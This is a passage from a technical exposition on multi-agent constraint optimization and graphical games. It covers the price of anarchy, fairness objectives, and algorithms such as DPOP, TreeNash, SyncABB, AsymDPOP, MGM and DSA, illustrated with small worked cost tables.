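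The two-agent table has only one equilibrium, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 8.73/7, or about 1.25. In a symmetric DCOP, the price of stability measured by global cost is 1 because the optimum is an equilibrium, but the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large. In the meeting problem, the early meeting costs 9 and the late one costs 0, so the price of anarchy is infinite. Measured in the original rewards, the ratio is only 10 to 1. Adding a constant to all the costs changes these ratios without changing any agent's choices, so they mean little unless zero cost has a definite meaning.

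Cooperation does not always require a sacrifice, even when the price of anarchy is large. In *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (2026), six travellers move between the corners of a triangle, two starting from each corner. If all of them take the direct edge, each meets someone coming the other way and incurs a cost of 1. No traveller can reduce its cost by changing its route alone. If they all go round in the same direction, every traveller's cost is 0. This optimum is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1 and the travellers only need to coordinate.

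Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, find the same difficulty in networks where neighbours share payoffs. Suppose each player can choose either a colour of its own or a colour available to everyone, and neighbours with matching colours each earn 1. If all players choose their own colours, nobody earns anything and nobody can change that alone. Letting groups switch together whenever every member gains limits the loss. If no group of up to $k$ of the $n$ players can gain this way, the best possible total payoff is at most $2(n-1)/(k-1)$ times the current total, or twice the current total when $k = n$. Such a stable outcome may not exist, however. A coordinator could instead fix the choices of $k$ players to match some target outcome, and every equilibrium among the remaining players would then yield at least $k/n$ of the target's total payoff.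 Dividing the shared payoffs unequally between neighbours does not help in general.

In other networks, a very small sacrifice is enough. Anshelevich and colleagues study users who each need a connection through a network, where each link has a fixed price that its users split equally. As an ADCOP constraint, a link charges each user that share and everyone else nothing. Suppose ten users, numbered 1 to 10, start from the same point and can all share a route that costs 1.01. Each user i also has a private route that costs 1/i, so user 1's costs 1 and user 10's costs 1/10.

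If everyone shares, each user pays 0.101, but user 10 would pay only 0.1 on its private route. Once user 10 leaves, the other nine pay about 0.112 each, so user 9 leaves for its private route at 0.111. The rest follow one by one until nobody shares. The total cost rises from 1.01 to about 2.93, and user 1 pays 1, about ten times as much as before. User 10 could prevent this by accepting an extra cost of 0.001.

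The same example shows the worst that can happen in such games. Write $H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$, let $p_e$ be the price of link $e$, and let $x_e$ be the number of users on it in outcome $S$. Anshelevich and colleagues use the potential

$$\Phi(S) = \sum_e p_e H(x_e)$$

with $H(0) = 0$. A user who joins a link as its $x$-th user pays $p_e/x$, and the potential rises by the same amount, so this is an exact potential. For every link in use, $H(x_e)$ lies between 1 and $H(k)$, where $k$ is now the number of users. The potential is therefore at least the total cost and at most $H(k)$ times the total cost. Now start at an optimal outcome $S^*$ and let the users make selfish moves until none of them can save any more. Each move lowers the potential, so the equilibrium $S$ at which they stop satisfies

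$$\text{cost}(S) \le \Phi(S) \le \Phi(S^*) \le H(k)\,\text{cost}(S^*)$$

The price of stability is thus at most $H(k)$, which grows only logarithmically with the number of users, but the price of anarchy can be as high as $k$. If two parallel links cost 1 and $k$ and all $k$ users are on the expensive one, each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after moving alone to the cheap link, so nobody has a reason to switch.

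There are also bounds that cover every equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explains a well-known one for congestion games, in which the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose that this cost is a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of users. In an equilibrium $s$, no player can gain by switching to its action in the optimum $s^*$. With $C$ for the total cost, this gives

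$$C(s) \le \sum_i c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \tfrac{5}{3} C(s^*) + \tfrac{1}{3} C(s)$$

and therefore $C(s) \le \tfrac{5}{2} C(s^*)$. The right-hand inequality holds for any two outcomes, whether or not they are equilibria, so the bound extends to mixed equilibria. Full cooperation can therefore save such a group at most 60 per cent of what selfish play would cost. Often it will save less: in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026), the bound on the price of anarchy often falls once equilibria have to be stable by some margin.

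### Why should the agent that pays agree?

A lower total is a reason for the group. The agent whose own cost goes up may need a different one.

If all the agents have the same owner, one agent can accept a higher cost because the owner bears every agent's cost. A sensor that drains its battery so that its neighbours can save theirs only shifts a cost between the owner's devices. This assumes that nobody except the owner cares about an individual agent's cost.

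That assumption fails for employees, but they too accept losses for their organisation. *Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search* (Grubshtein, Zivan and Meisels, 2012) gives the example of factory workers who take unpopular shifts, and of staff who postpone or cancel meetings when the organisation needs them to. Employees are paid, and in the long run they depend on the organisation's success. This argument assumes that enough of that success reaches the person who takes the loss. Grubshtein and colleagues also expect workers to cooperate only while their own results stay above some threshold, which may depend on how much they lose, how evenly the burden is shared or whether they are compensated.

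Another argument is that gains and losses even out over many problems. If the two agents in the table meet repeatedly and the protocol alternates between ax and ay, their average costs are 4.5 and 2.5, as with the coin. But a rule that minimises each total separately ignores who took the loss last time. In a meeting scheduler, moving the person with the emptiest calendar usually adds the least cost, so that person may have to move every week. Losses even out only if the costs vary enough from one problem to the next or the protocol takes past losses into account. The agents also have to stay in the group long enough to benefit.

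Compensation removes the loss. At ay, agent 2 could pay agent 1 anything between 0.6 and 2.33, and both would be better off than in the mixed equilibrium. Whenever a change lowers the total cost, the winners save more than the losers lose, so the winners can compensate the losers and still gain. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) studies self-interested agents who exchange indivisible resources and accept only deals that benefit them. Such agents can reach the allocation with the highest total utility if they can make side payments, although a single deal may have to involve many agents and resources at once. Without side payments, they can still reach a Pareto efficient allocation, but its total utility may be lower.

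Compensation assumes that agents have money and that using it is acceptable. Netzer, Meisels and Zivan (2015), in *Distributed envy minimization for resource allocation*, doubt that a hospital would want nurses to pay one another to swap shifts. Compensation also assumes that agents report their costs truthfully, which is why Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, in *M-DPOP*, combine a DCOP algorithm with payments that give agents a reason to be honest.

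A protocol can sometimes guarantee in advance that no agent will lose by cooperating. Grubshtein and Meisels prove this for a game in which each user of a network either downloads a file or waits for a neighbour to do so. A user who downloads the file gains $1 - c$. A user who waits gains 1 if a neighbour downloads it and nothing otherwise. Users know how many neighbours they have, but not how many their neighbours have. In equilibrium, users with few neighbours download and the rest wait, some of them in vain. In an example with eight users and $c = 0.7$, two users download, two others benefit and four get nothing, for a total gain of 2.6. Under the cooperative solution, four users download and the total rises to 5.2, with four users gaining more than in equilibrium and none gaining less.

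The users get this guarantee by handing the decision to software agents that they cannot override. The solution need not be an equilibrium, so a user who kept control might want to deviate from it. Part of the improvement probably comes from better information, since the equilibrium describes users who know little about the network, while the agents solve the problem for the actual network. The agents minimise a separate set of costs, which Grubshtein and Meisels designed to protect every user, rather than maximising the sum of the users' gains. Grubshtein and Meisels warn that the guarantee can fail if the agents find only a local optimum.

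### Objections to minimising the sum

The most obvious objection is that minimising the total cost guarantees nothing to any individual agent. A protocol that does so selects costs of 0 and 100 over costs of 51 each. Grubshtein and Meisels acknowledge that the best solution for the group may leave some participants with extremely low gains. The group saves 2 and could share the saving through compensation, but if the agents cannot pay one another, the agent with a cost of 100 gains nothing from it.

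Minimising the sum of the agents' costs also requires a common scale, such as money or hours. Suppose agent 2 in the two-agent table measures its costs in units half as large, so that all its numbers double. The totals at ax and ay become 11 and 8, and ay is the only optimum. If agent 1's numbers double instead, the totals are 10 and 13, and ax is the only optimum. Whoever chooses the scale therefore partly decides which agent bears more of the cost. The mixed equilibrium has the same probabilities with the original units and with either change, because each agent compares only its own costs. Pareto efficiency doesn't depend on the units either. The constraints in a symmetric DCOP already have their costs on one scale, so it is easy to overlook the assumption that the agents' costs are comparable.

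DCOP agents can pursue other objectives. In *SOCIAL DCOP*, Netzer and Meisels (2011) build measures of social welfare into the global objective. Endriss and colleagues regard the choice of measure as a design decision that depends on the application. For a satellite that several owners funded jointly, they suggest judging outcomes by the worst-off agent, because each owner expects a fair share. For online commerce between agents with few commitments to one another, they consider the sum over all agents more appropriate.

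Minimising the highest local cost would select ax, where the higher of the two costs is 4, over ay, where it is 6. Both outcomes have the same total, so the fairer choice does not increase the total cost here. In other problems, it can lead to a much higher total. For example, the rule would select costs of 50 for each of three agents over costs of 51, 0 and 0, although the second outcome has a total that is 99 lower. The rule also depends only on the highest cost. The leximin rule corrects this by comparing the second-highest costs if the highest are equal, then the third-highest, and so on.

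The rule also doesn't guarantee that everyone does better than under selfish play. In the two-agent table, ax gives agent 2 a cost of 4, compared with 3.33 under selfish play. However, Grubshtein and Meisels (2010), in *Cost of cooperation for scheduling meetings*, found that in a simple two-person meeting game, maximising the smaller gain leaves neither person worse off than in their worst equilibrium. The rule also still needs the agents' costs to be on a common scale. If agent 2's costs double, the worst cost is 8 at ax and 6 at ay, so the rule selects ay instead.

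Trying to help the worst-off agent has a practical drawback, because someone has to know which agent that is. As Endriss and colleagues point out, this requires information about every agent in the system. By contrast, an agent can tell whether a move lowers the sum by knowing only how the move affects itself and its neighbours.

Envy is another possible objective. Netzer and colleagues define an agent's envy as the difference between the value it places on another agent's bundle of resources and the value it places on its own. If it envies several agents, only the largest difference counts. In their example, agent 1 values resource $r_1$ at 3 and $r_2$ at 0, agent 2 values them at 3 and 6, and agent 3 at 0 and 4. Leaving aside allocations that give a resource to an agent with no use for it, there are four possibilities:

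| Who gets $r_1$ | Who gets $r_2$ | Sum of utilities | Total envy | Worst envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | Agent 2 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent 1 | Agent 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Two allocations tie for the highest sum, and minimising total envy selects the fairer one. Minimising the worst envy instead selects the allocation in the third row, which lowers the sum from 9 to 7 and leaves agent 1 with nothing.

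Envy partly avoids the problem of scale because each agent judges all the bundles by its own values, so whether an allocation is envy-free does not depend on anyone's units. But with indivisible resources an envy-free allocation may not exist, and adding up or comparing amounts of envy requires a common scale. Netzer and colleagues also consider measuring envy as a ratio, which removes the units but does not work for an agent that places no value on its own bundle. Low envy does not imply efficiency, since some agents may still want to exchange resources even though this would increase envy, so they also propose a method that looks for low envy only among Pareto efficient allocations. Envy also applies most naturally to things that agents could swap. It is harder to say what it would mean for agent 1 to envy agent 2's position in the two-agent table, where they choose between different actions.

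*Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* describes Lorenz optimality as a compromise between optimising the sum and protecting the worst-off agent. For costs, the test compares the highest cost, the sum of the two highest, the sum of the three highest and so on up to the total. One outcome beats another if none of these figures is higher and at least one is lower. ax beats ay because its highest cost is lower and its total is the same. The test does not rank costs of 0 and 100 against costs of 51 each, since the first pair has the lower total and the second has the lower maximum.

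## How is an optimum computed, and how is an equilibrium computed?

Checking every outcome to find an optimum or an equilibrium soon becomes impractical, since twenty agents with two choices each have more than a million possible outcomes. If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, the agents can avoid most of this work by passing messages to their neighbours. The messages contain different information depending on whether the agents are looking for an optimum or an equilibrium.

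### Two kinds of message

Petcu and Faltings, in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization* (2005), introduced DPOP, an algorithm that finds an optimum. On a tree, the agents first choose one of themselves as the root. Every other agent then has one parent, which is its neighbour on the way to the root, and its remaining neighbours are its children. Messages start from the leaves, the agents without children, and travel towards the root. Petcu and Faltings maximise rewards. In terms of costs, the message from agent $i$ to its parent $p$ is

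$$m_{i \to p}(x_p) = \min_{x_i} \Big[ u_i(x_i) + f_{ip}(x_i, x_p) + \sum_{c} m_{c \to i}(x_i) \Big]$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s private cost, $f_{ip}$ is the constraint it shares with its parent, and the sum runs over its children. For each value the parent might choose, the message gives the lowest cost that $i$'s whole branch can achieve, including the constraint with the parent.

In the earlier symmetric example, x has a private cost of 2 for a and 1 for b, y has a private cost of 4 for a and 7 for b, and a mismatch costs 10. Suppose x is the root. If x chooses a, y's lowest-cost reply is a, at a cost of 4 instead of 17. If x chooses b, y's lowest-cost reply is b, at a cost of 7 instead of 14. So y sends x the costs 4 and 7. Adding its own private costs, x gets 6 for a and 8 for b, and chooses a. It then tells y, which looks up its stored reply to a.

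TreeNash, the algorithm that Kearns and colleagues developed for graphical games, also sends messages from the leaves to the root and back. Leaving randomisation aside for now, each agent sends its parent a table with a yes or a no for every pair of actions the two could play. A yes means that, if they play that pair, the agent and every agent below it can all be playing best responses. In the example, y enters yes for aa and bb and no for the other two pairs. Then x checks whether it would switch from aa or bb. It would not, so it can pick either pair.

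The amounts in the DPOP message let x weigh the 3 that b would add to y's cost against the 1 that x would save. From the TreeNash table, x learns only that y would not deviate from aa or bb, not y's cost at either. In DPOP, x compares aa with bb, because y will adapt to whatever x chooses, whereas in TreeNash x keeps y's action fixed, so it compares aa with ba, and bb with ab.

With more agents, a pair can pass one check and fail the next. In the earlier three-agent chain, agents 1 and 2 earn 10 together if both choose 0 and 5 if both choose 1. Agents 2 and 3 earn 20 or 11 in the same way, and a mismatch earns nothing. Agent 1 is the root, and agent 3's best response is always to match agent 2. If agent 1 chooses 0, agent 2 can choose 0, with agent 3 also choosing 0. Agent 2 can also choose 1 if agent 3 does, because matching agent 3 then earns 11 and matching agent 1 only 10. Agent 2 enters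 yes for both pairs and lists the actions by its children that make each one possible. Agent 1 then rejects the second pair, since it would do better by matching agent 2. After agent 1 has checked all the pairs, two equilibria remain, one with everyone at 0 and one with everyone at 1. In DPOP, agent 2 would send only the best rewards for agent 1's two choices, 30 and 20, and agent 1 would choose 0.

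Chapman, Farinelli and colleagues, in *A Distributed Algorithm for Optimising over Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*, combine both kinds of information in one message. In their algorithm, Valued Nash Propagation, a message entry is finite if the agents in the branch can all play best responses, and infinitely bad otherwise. In the symmetric example, y would send 4 for aa, 7 for bb and infinite costs for the other pairs, and x would choose aa. DPOP gives the same answer because the optimum of a symmetric DCOP is always an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, minimising the total cost leads both players to cooperate, whereas Valued Nash Propagation returns the only equilibrium, in which neither cooperates.

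### Randomised strategies

If players can randomise, a TreeNash table needs infinitely many entries, one for every pair of probabilities. Kearns and colleagues therefore allow only probabilities that are multiples of a small step $\tau$, but an equilibrium may fall between these grid points. Besides aa and bb, the symmetric example has a third equilibrium, in which x plays a with probability 0.35 and y plays a with probability 0.55. A grid with a step of 0.1 contains neither number. At the nearby point where x plays a with probability 0.4 and y with probability 0.5, x could lower its expected cost by 0.4 and y by 0.5. An algorithm that required exact best responses would miss this equilibrium, and in a game with only a mixed equilibrium it might find nothing. The grid version therefore accepts any strategy that a player could improve on by at most $\varepsilon$. An outcome in which every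 player meets this looser condition is called an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

Suppose all payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the largest neighbourhood has $k$ members. Kearns and colleagues prove that the grid has an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium close to every exact equilibrium if

$$\tau \le \min\left( \frac{\varepsilon}{2^{k+2}\, k \log k},\; \frac{2}{k \log^2 (k/2)} \right)$$

The grid step depends on the size of the neighbourhoods, not on the number of players, so a long chain does not need a finer grid than a short one. The bound is conservative. In an example with eight players, Kearns and colleagues use a step of 0.01 for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, which is much coarser than the step the proof requires.

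Large neighbourhoods take a long time to process, however, because a player has to go through the combinations of its neighbours' strategies on the grid. Kearns and colleagues describe the running time as polynomial in the size of the game, but the number of combinations they count has $k$ in the exponent, so this is true only if $k$ is fixed. Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, give the running time's dependence on $k$ as $(2^k/\varepsilon)^k$ and show how to remove it when the number of actions is bounded. They round expected payoffs as well as probabilities, so a player can add up its neighbours' contributions one at a time, keeping only a rounded running total. The gain is greatest when a player's payoff is a sum of small tables, one for each neighbour, since a single table over $k$ players with two actions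 each already has $2^k$ entries.

Kearns and colleagues also give an exact version for two actions, which stores the yes entries as rectangles instead of points on a grid. In the symmetric example, y's entries form three line segments. If x plays a with probability below 0.35, y's best response is b; above 0.35, it is a; and at exactly 0.35, any mixture is a best response. The best responses of x meet these segments at three points, the three equilibria. In a larger tree, the number of rectangles can multiply at every step, up to $3^n$ at the root for $n$ players, so the exact version may take exponential time.

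### Networks with loops

DPOP handles loops by arranging the agents in a pseudotree, a tree that uses only some of the links, chosen so that each remaining link connects an agent to one of its ancestors. In a ring of four, agent 1 can be the root, with agents 2, 3 and 4 below it in a line. The remaining link joins agent 4 to agent 1. Agent 4's best choice depends on both of its neighbours, so it sends agent 3 a table with an entry for each pair of values of agents 3 and 1. Agent 3 works out its best value for each pair of values of agents 2 and 1, and sends agent 2 a table over those pairs. Agent 2 sends agent 1 one number for each of agent 1's values.

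A ring of twenty agents works the same way. If each agent has two values, the agents send nineteen cost messages, each with at most four entries. Petcu and Faltings point out that a backtracking search, which tries the values of one agent after another, can instead take time exponential in the length of the ring.

In denser networks, the number of cost messages is still one less than the number of agents, but the size of the largest message grows exponentially with the pseudotree's induced width, which is the largest number of ancestors whose values a single message must cover. Whether DPOP is practical therefore depends more on the shape of the network than on the number of agents. In their first experiments, Petcu and Faltings used DPOP to solve sensor-assignment problems with 400 sensors and up to 40 targets. An earlier algorithm had handled at most 100 sensors and 18 targets.

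To find equilibria in a network with loops, Kearns and colleagues merge players into groups until the network becomes a tree. Each group acts like one player whose actions are the combinations of its members' actions. The algorithm must also check that each member plays a best response to the others in the group. The running time is exponential in the size of the largest group.

Chapman and colleagues pass messages round the loops repeatedly instead of merging players, then use a backtracking search to assemble a consistent outcome. They tested this on rings with extra links across them, running 100 games for each of six sizes from 4 to 24 agents. For every size, at least 82 per cent of the runs found the best pure equilibrium. When a run found a worse one, that equilibrium's value was on average within about 2 per cent of the best.

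Chapman and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that if a game has no pure equilibrium, the messages will show this by eventually ruling out every entry. Suppose three players in a ring each have two actions, and each wants to differ from the player before it. There is no pure equilibrium, because choices cannot alternate around a ring of three. But they can alternate along an open chain of any length, and messages passed around the ring rule out only what they would rule out on an endless chain. The entries in which neighbours differ are therefore never ruled out, and only the backtracking search can show that no equilibrium exists.

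### How hard are these problems in general?

Finding the optimum of a DCOP is NP-hard because a DCOP can encode graph colouring. Suppose each agent in a network must choose one of three colours, and each pair of neighbours shares a constraint that costs 1 when their colours match. The optimum costs 0 exactly when the network has a colouring in which all neighbours differ, and deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-complete. A method that solved every DCOP in polynomial time would therefore do the same for every problem in NP (problems whose solutions are quick to check), and nobody knows such a method.

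Finding a pure equilibrium is also NP-hard, as a similar construction shows. The colouring agents have zero cost whatever they choose, and each link gets two extra players with two actions each. If the colours at the link's ends differ, the extra players also have zero cost. If the colours match, one extra player has a lower cost when their actions are the same and the other when they are different, so one of them can always lower its cost by switching. This game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when a valid colouring exists.

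A mixed equilibrium of the same game is easy to find. The colouring agents can choose anything while the added players toss coins, so finding one doesn't help determine whether a valid colouring exists. Every game has a mixed equilibrium, so the difficulty lies in finding one, not in deciding whether one exists. Theorists measure this difficulty with PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution must exist for roughly the same reason that a path in a finite network must have an end if it has a beginning and never branches.

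Ortiz and Irfan explain that finding an exact mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, even if each player's payoff is a sum over pairs of neighbours. They also cite Aviad Rubinstein's 2015 result that, for some fixed $\varepsilon$, even finding an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in networks where every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, though nobody has proved it. Finding a particular equilibrium can be harder still. Kearns and colleagues note that exactly computing the mixed equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even with two players.

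Theorists have often based more precise lower bounds on the exponential time hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that disproves the hypothesis, so lower bounds that assume it have lost their support. NP-hardness and PPAD-completeness do not depend on the hypothesis, and the new algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time.

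### Why ordinary search fails when costs are asymmetric

Many exact DCOP algorithms need less memory than DPOP because they search through the assignments instead of building tables. In synchronous branch and bound (SyncBB), the agents have a fixed order, and each passes a partial assignment to the next. Each agent adds a value for its own variable and the cost of its constraints with earlier agents. The bound is the lowest cost of any complete assignment found so far. Costs are never negative, so once a partial assignment costs as much as the bound, extending it can't produce a lower cost, and the search goes back to try another value.

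In a symmetric problem, the later agent in each constraint knows the whole cost, but in an ADCOP it knows only its own cost. If agent 1 goes first in the two-agent table with unequal costs, SyncBB counts only agent 2's costs and returns ay with a cost of 1. The true total is 7, which happens to be the lowest possible.

Grinshpoun and colleagues give an example with three agents in which the error makes SyncBB return a suboptimal solution. Agent 1 chooses between a and b, agent 2 between x and y, and agent 3 between i and j. SyncBB returns a, y and j, with an apparent cost of 2. But it leaves out agent 1's side of the constraints, which adds 10, so the real cost is 12. The optimum is b, x and i, with a cost of 11. Grinshpoun and colleagues point out that most other exact DCOP algorithms fail in the same way.

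Their first repair lets SyncBB reach a complete assignment and then sends it back up the line so that the earlier agents can add their sides of the cost. This is correct but wasteful. Suppose the bound is 11 and agents 1 and 2 have chosen b and y, which cost 13 between them, as in the two-agent table. The search has counted only agent 2's 8, so agent 3 still has to choose a value. The total reaches the bound only on the way back, and agent 3 then has to try its other value, which cannot help. Grinshpoun and colleagues dropped this version after it performed badly in tests.

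Their better algorithm, SyncABB, checks both sides as it goes. Each time an agent chooses a value, the partial assignment travels back through the earlier agents, which add their sides of the new costs. If the total reaches the bound, the agent that just chose must try another value. In the case above, agent 1 adds 5 to agent 2's 8, and agent 2 must change its value before agent 3 is involved.

On the two-agent table, SyncABB starts with agent 1 choosing a. Agent 2 tries x, at a cost of 4, and agent 1 adds its own cost of 3, so the first solution has a total cost of 7. Agent 2 then tries y, which lowers its cost to 1 but raises agent 1's to 6, so the total is still 7 and the first solution is kept. Agent 1 switches to b. With x the total is 2 + 7 = 9, and with y agent 2's own cost of 8 already exceeds the bound of 7. The algorithm returns ax. The order in which agent 2 tries its values breaks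 the tie between ax and ay. If it had tried y first, the algorithm would have returned ay, and agent 1's cost would have been 6 instead of 3.

Grinshpoun and colleagues also tested an asynchronous algorithm, ATWB, in which an agent that has just chosen a value sends copies of the partial assignment to earlier and later agents at the same time. On random problems with ten agents and ten values each, SyncABB needed less computation than ATWB on most problems, and fewer messages. For symmetric DCOPs, the asynchronous approach had been faster.

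SyncABB did about 30 to 40 per cent more computation than ordinary SyncBB did on the disclosed totals, and sent nearly ten times as many messages. On problems where most combinations carried a cost, ATWB did almost a hundred times as much computation as its symmetric counterpart.

### Copying variables or delaying choices

In the older method, Private Events as Variables (PEAV), each agent keeps copies of its neighbours' variables. This lets agents use ordinary exact algorithms, but it makes the problem much bigger. For example, ten agents with constraints between 40 per cent of the pairs have 18 constraints. Each one requires two copied variables, so the ten variables become 46 and the 18 constraints become 72. Half of the 72 hold the agents' individual costs, and the other half keep the copies equal to the originals.

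To compare the two approaches, Grinshpoun and colleagues had to use small problems with six agents and six values each. SyncABB and ATWB were several orders of magnitude faster than three of the four ordinary algorithms they ran on the PEAV version. One of these three, which builds tables as DPOP does, ran out of its two gigabytes of memory on the harder problems. The fourth algorithm, BnB-ADOPT, was about as fast as SyncABB and ATWB. It works well on sparse networks, and PEAV produces very sparse ones, with only about 7 per cent of pairs of variables linked in the ten-agent case. But it sent many more messages and slowed down sharply as the original networks became denser. None of the four could finish the ten-agent problem set.

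DPOP has trouble with asymmetric costs because each agent chooses its best reply before sending its message up the tree. The reply that minimises the agent's own cost may impose a high cost on its parent, and the agent does not know the parent's costs. *AsymDPOP* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) solves this by delaying the choice. An agent leaves its variable open in the table it sends, and its neighbours higher in the tree add their own costs for the constraints they share with it. The variable's value is chosen only by the highest of these neighbours, which has the complete cost.

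They illustrate this with four agents. Agent 1 is the root, agent 2 is its child, and agents 3 and 4 are the children of agent 2. Agent 4 also has a constraint with agent 1. Agent 3 sends its costs to agent 2, which adds its own side of the costs and can then find the best value for agent 3, because agent 3's value affects no one else. Agent 2 cannot do this for agent 4 without agent 1's side of the costs, so it passes the table to agent 1 with agent 4's variable still open. Agent 1 then chooses values for itself, agent 2 and agent 4, and the decisions are sent back down the tree.

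The delay can make the tables much larger. In a chain of $n$ agents, each with $d$ possible values and a constraint with the root, ordinary DPOP on symmetric costs needs tables of only $d^2$ entries. With delayed choices, no variable can be settled before the root, and a single table over all the variables would have $d^n$ entries. Deng and colleagues avoid this by sending several small tables without combining them first, which reduces the space needed to the order of $nd^3$. The root can then settle the variables one at a time.

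In sparse random problems with three values per agent, Deng and colleagues tested their algorithm, AsymDPOP, with up to 24 agents. The search algorithms could handle fewer than 20, and DPOP with PEAV fewer than 12. AsymDPOP also sent far less data than the search algorithms. But on dense networks, two newer search algorithms that use a pseudotree needed less computation than AsymDPOP, because they could rule out large parts of the search early.

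### Searching for an equilibrium when payoffs are private

Players in a graphical game may not want to give their payoffs to a central solver. On a tree, they can instead run TreeNash themselves, since it needs only messages between neighbours and each player fills in its yes-or-no entries from its own payoff table.

*Distributed Search for Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Litov and Meisels, 2016) adapts the back-and-forth checking of SyncABB to find pure equilibria on any network. The players choose actions in a fixed order. After choosing, a player asks each earlier neighbour whether that neighbour's action could still be a best response. The neighbour answers yes or no, whereas in SyncABB the earlier agents would add amounts to a total. A single no rules out the latest choice, however much the other players would gain from it.

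A player often has to say whether its current action could be a best response before all its neighbours have chosen, so it uses bounds on its costs. Suppose the neighbours that have already chosen give it a cost of 6 for its current action and 1 for an alternative, and one undecided neighbour may add anything from 0 to 3 to either. The current action will cost at least 6 and the alternative at most 4, so the current action cannot be a best response and the player answers no. If the ranges overlapped, it would answer yes for the time being, and the search would continue.

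The two-agent table with unequal costs has no pure equilibrium, so the search ends without a solution. Agent 1 chooses a, and agent 2 responds with y and asks whether a is still acceptable. Agent 1 answers no and tries b. Agent 2 responds with x, and agent 1 again answers no. The agents have now ruled out every option without telling each other any of their costs.

On larger networks, Litov and Meisels use a pseudotree so that separate branches can search at the same time. Where branches meet, a player combines their partial solutions and checks whether its own action is a best response to each combination. In tests with 10 to 20 players, the full algorithm was about ten times faster, mostly because of the pseudotree, but it revealed at most 7 per cent of the players' private information.

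## What happens when each agent improves one choice at a time?

On large networks with many loops, exact algorithms take too long or run out of memory, so agents usually turn to local search. Each agent starts with a choice, often a random one, and revises it over many rounds, exchanging messages only with its neighbours. Local search does not guarantee an optimum. Agents that look only at their own costs can still be sure of reaching an equilibrium if costs are symmetric, but if costs are asymmetric, they may keep cycling through the same choices unless they tell one another what their moves would cost.

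### Two simple rules

In the distributed stochastic algorithm (DSA), each agent tells its neighbours its current choice and works out its best response to theirs. If switching would lower its local cost, it switches with a fixed probability. The randomness matters because neighbours act at the same time. Suppose one agent in the meeting problem has picked 7:00 and the other 1:00. If both always switched, they would swap times forever. If each switches with probability 1/2, they have an even chance of agreeing in each round, because agreement requires exactly one of them to switch, but they are equally likely to agree on either time.

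In maximum gain message (MGM), each agent also tells its neighbours how much it could reduce its own local cost. It switches only if its reduction is larger than any of theirs, and a fixed numbering breaks ties. In the meeting problem, the agent at seven o'clock could reduce its cost by 110 and the agent at one o'clock could reduce its cost by 101, so the agent at seven moves and they meet at one.

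With symmetric costs, MGM lowers the global cost in every round in which anyone moves. When one agent moves alone, the global cost changes by exactly as much as that agent's local cost. Several agents may move in the same round, but no two of them are neighbours, so no constraint covers more than one of them and their reductions simply add up. If $M$ is the set of agents that move and $g_i$ is agent $i$'s reduction, then

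$$C(s_{\text{new}}) = C(s_{\text{old}}) - \sum_{i \in M} g_i$$

The agents can never return to an outcome they have left, and there are finitely many outcomes, so the process must stop. It cannot stop while any agent could reduce its cost by changing its choice, because the agent with the largest possible reduction in the whole network would still move. It therefore ends at a pure Nash equilibrium, which in a symmetric DCOP is also a local optimum.

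The outcome MGM settles on may be a poor one. If both agents start at seven, MGM leaves them there. In a variant called MGM-2, an agent can propose a joint move to one neighbour, so the two could go to one o'clock together. Chapman and colleagues explain that such a pair evaluates its options by adding up the two agents' local costs and subtracting the cost of any constraint they share, which they would otherwise count twice. Larger groups can do the same, but their messages grow exponentially with the size of the group.

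On symmetric problems, DSA usually finds better solutions than MGM, although the global cost can rise along the way. Researchers still compare new methods with both, as *Dynamic Conflict Clustering with Lightweight Learning and Strategic Repair* (2026) does for graph colouring. *GDBA Revisited* (2025) tests a local search that adds penalties to high-cost constraints whenever the agents get stuck. This search outperformed DSA and MGM-2. On grid-shaped networks, it also beat a version of Max-sum, in which neighbours pass running totals of costs around the network, by about 4 to 6 per cent.

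### Going round in circles

DSA and MGM agents consider only their own costs, so when costs are asymmetric they ignore how their moves affect others. Suppose the agents in the two-agent table run MGM and start at the outcome *by*, where the costs are 5 and 8.

| Move | Cost to the agent that moves | Cost to the other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 goes from by to bx | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 | 13 → 9 |
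| Agent 1 goes from bx to ax | 7 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 9 → 7 |
| Agent 2 goes from ax to ay | 4 → 1 | 3 → 6 | 7 → 7 |
| Agent 1 goes from ay to by | 6 → 5 | 1 → 8 | 7 → 13 |

After four moves they are back at by, and the loop repeats. Each move lowers the cost of the agent that makes it, but the last one raises the other agent's cost by far more. The total cost averages 9 over the loop, slightly more than the 8.73 of the mixed equilibrium. If the agents stop after a fixed number of rounds, they may end up at an optimum or at the worst outcome in the table. At each outcome exactly one agent can lower its own cost by moving, so DSA takes them round the same loop with pauses.

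Even if the agents settle, they may not reach a local optimum. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma start by cooperating, MGM raises the total cost from 14 to 16 and then to 18, where it stops, although either player could lower the total by cooperating again.

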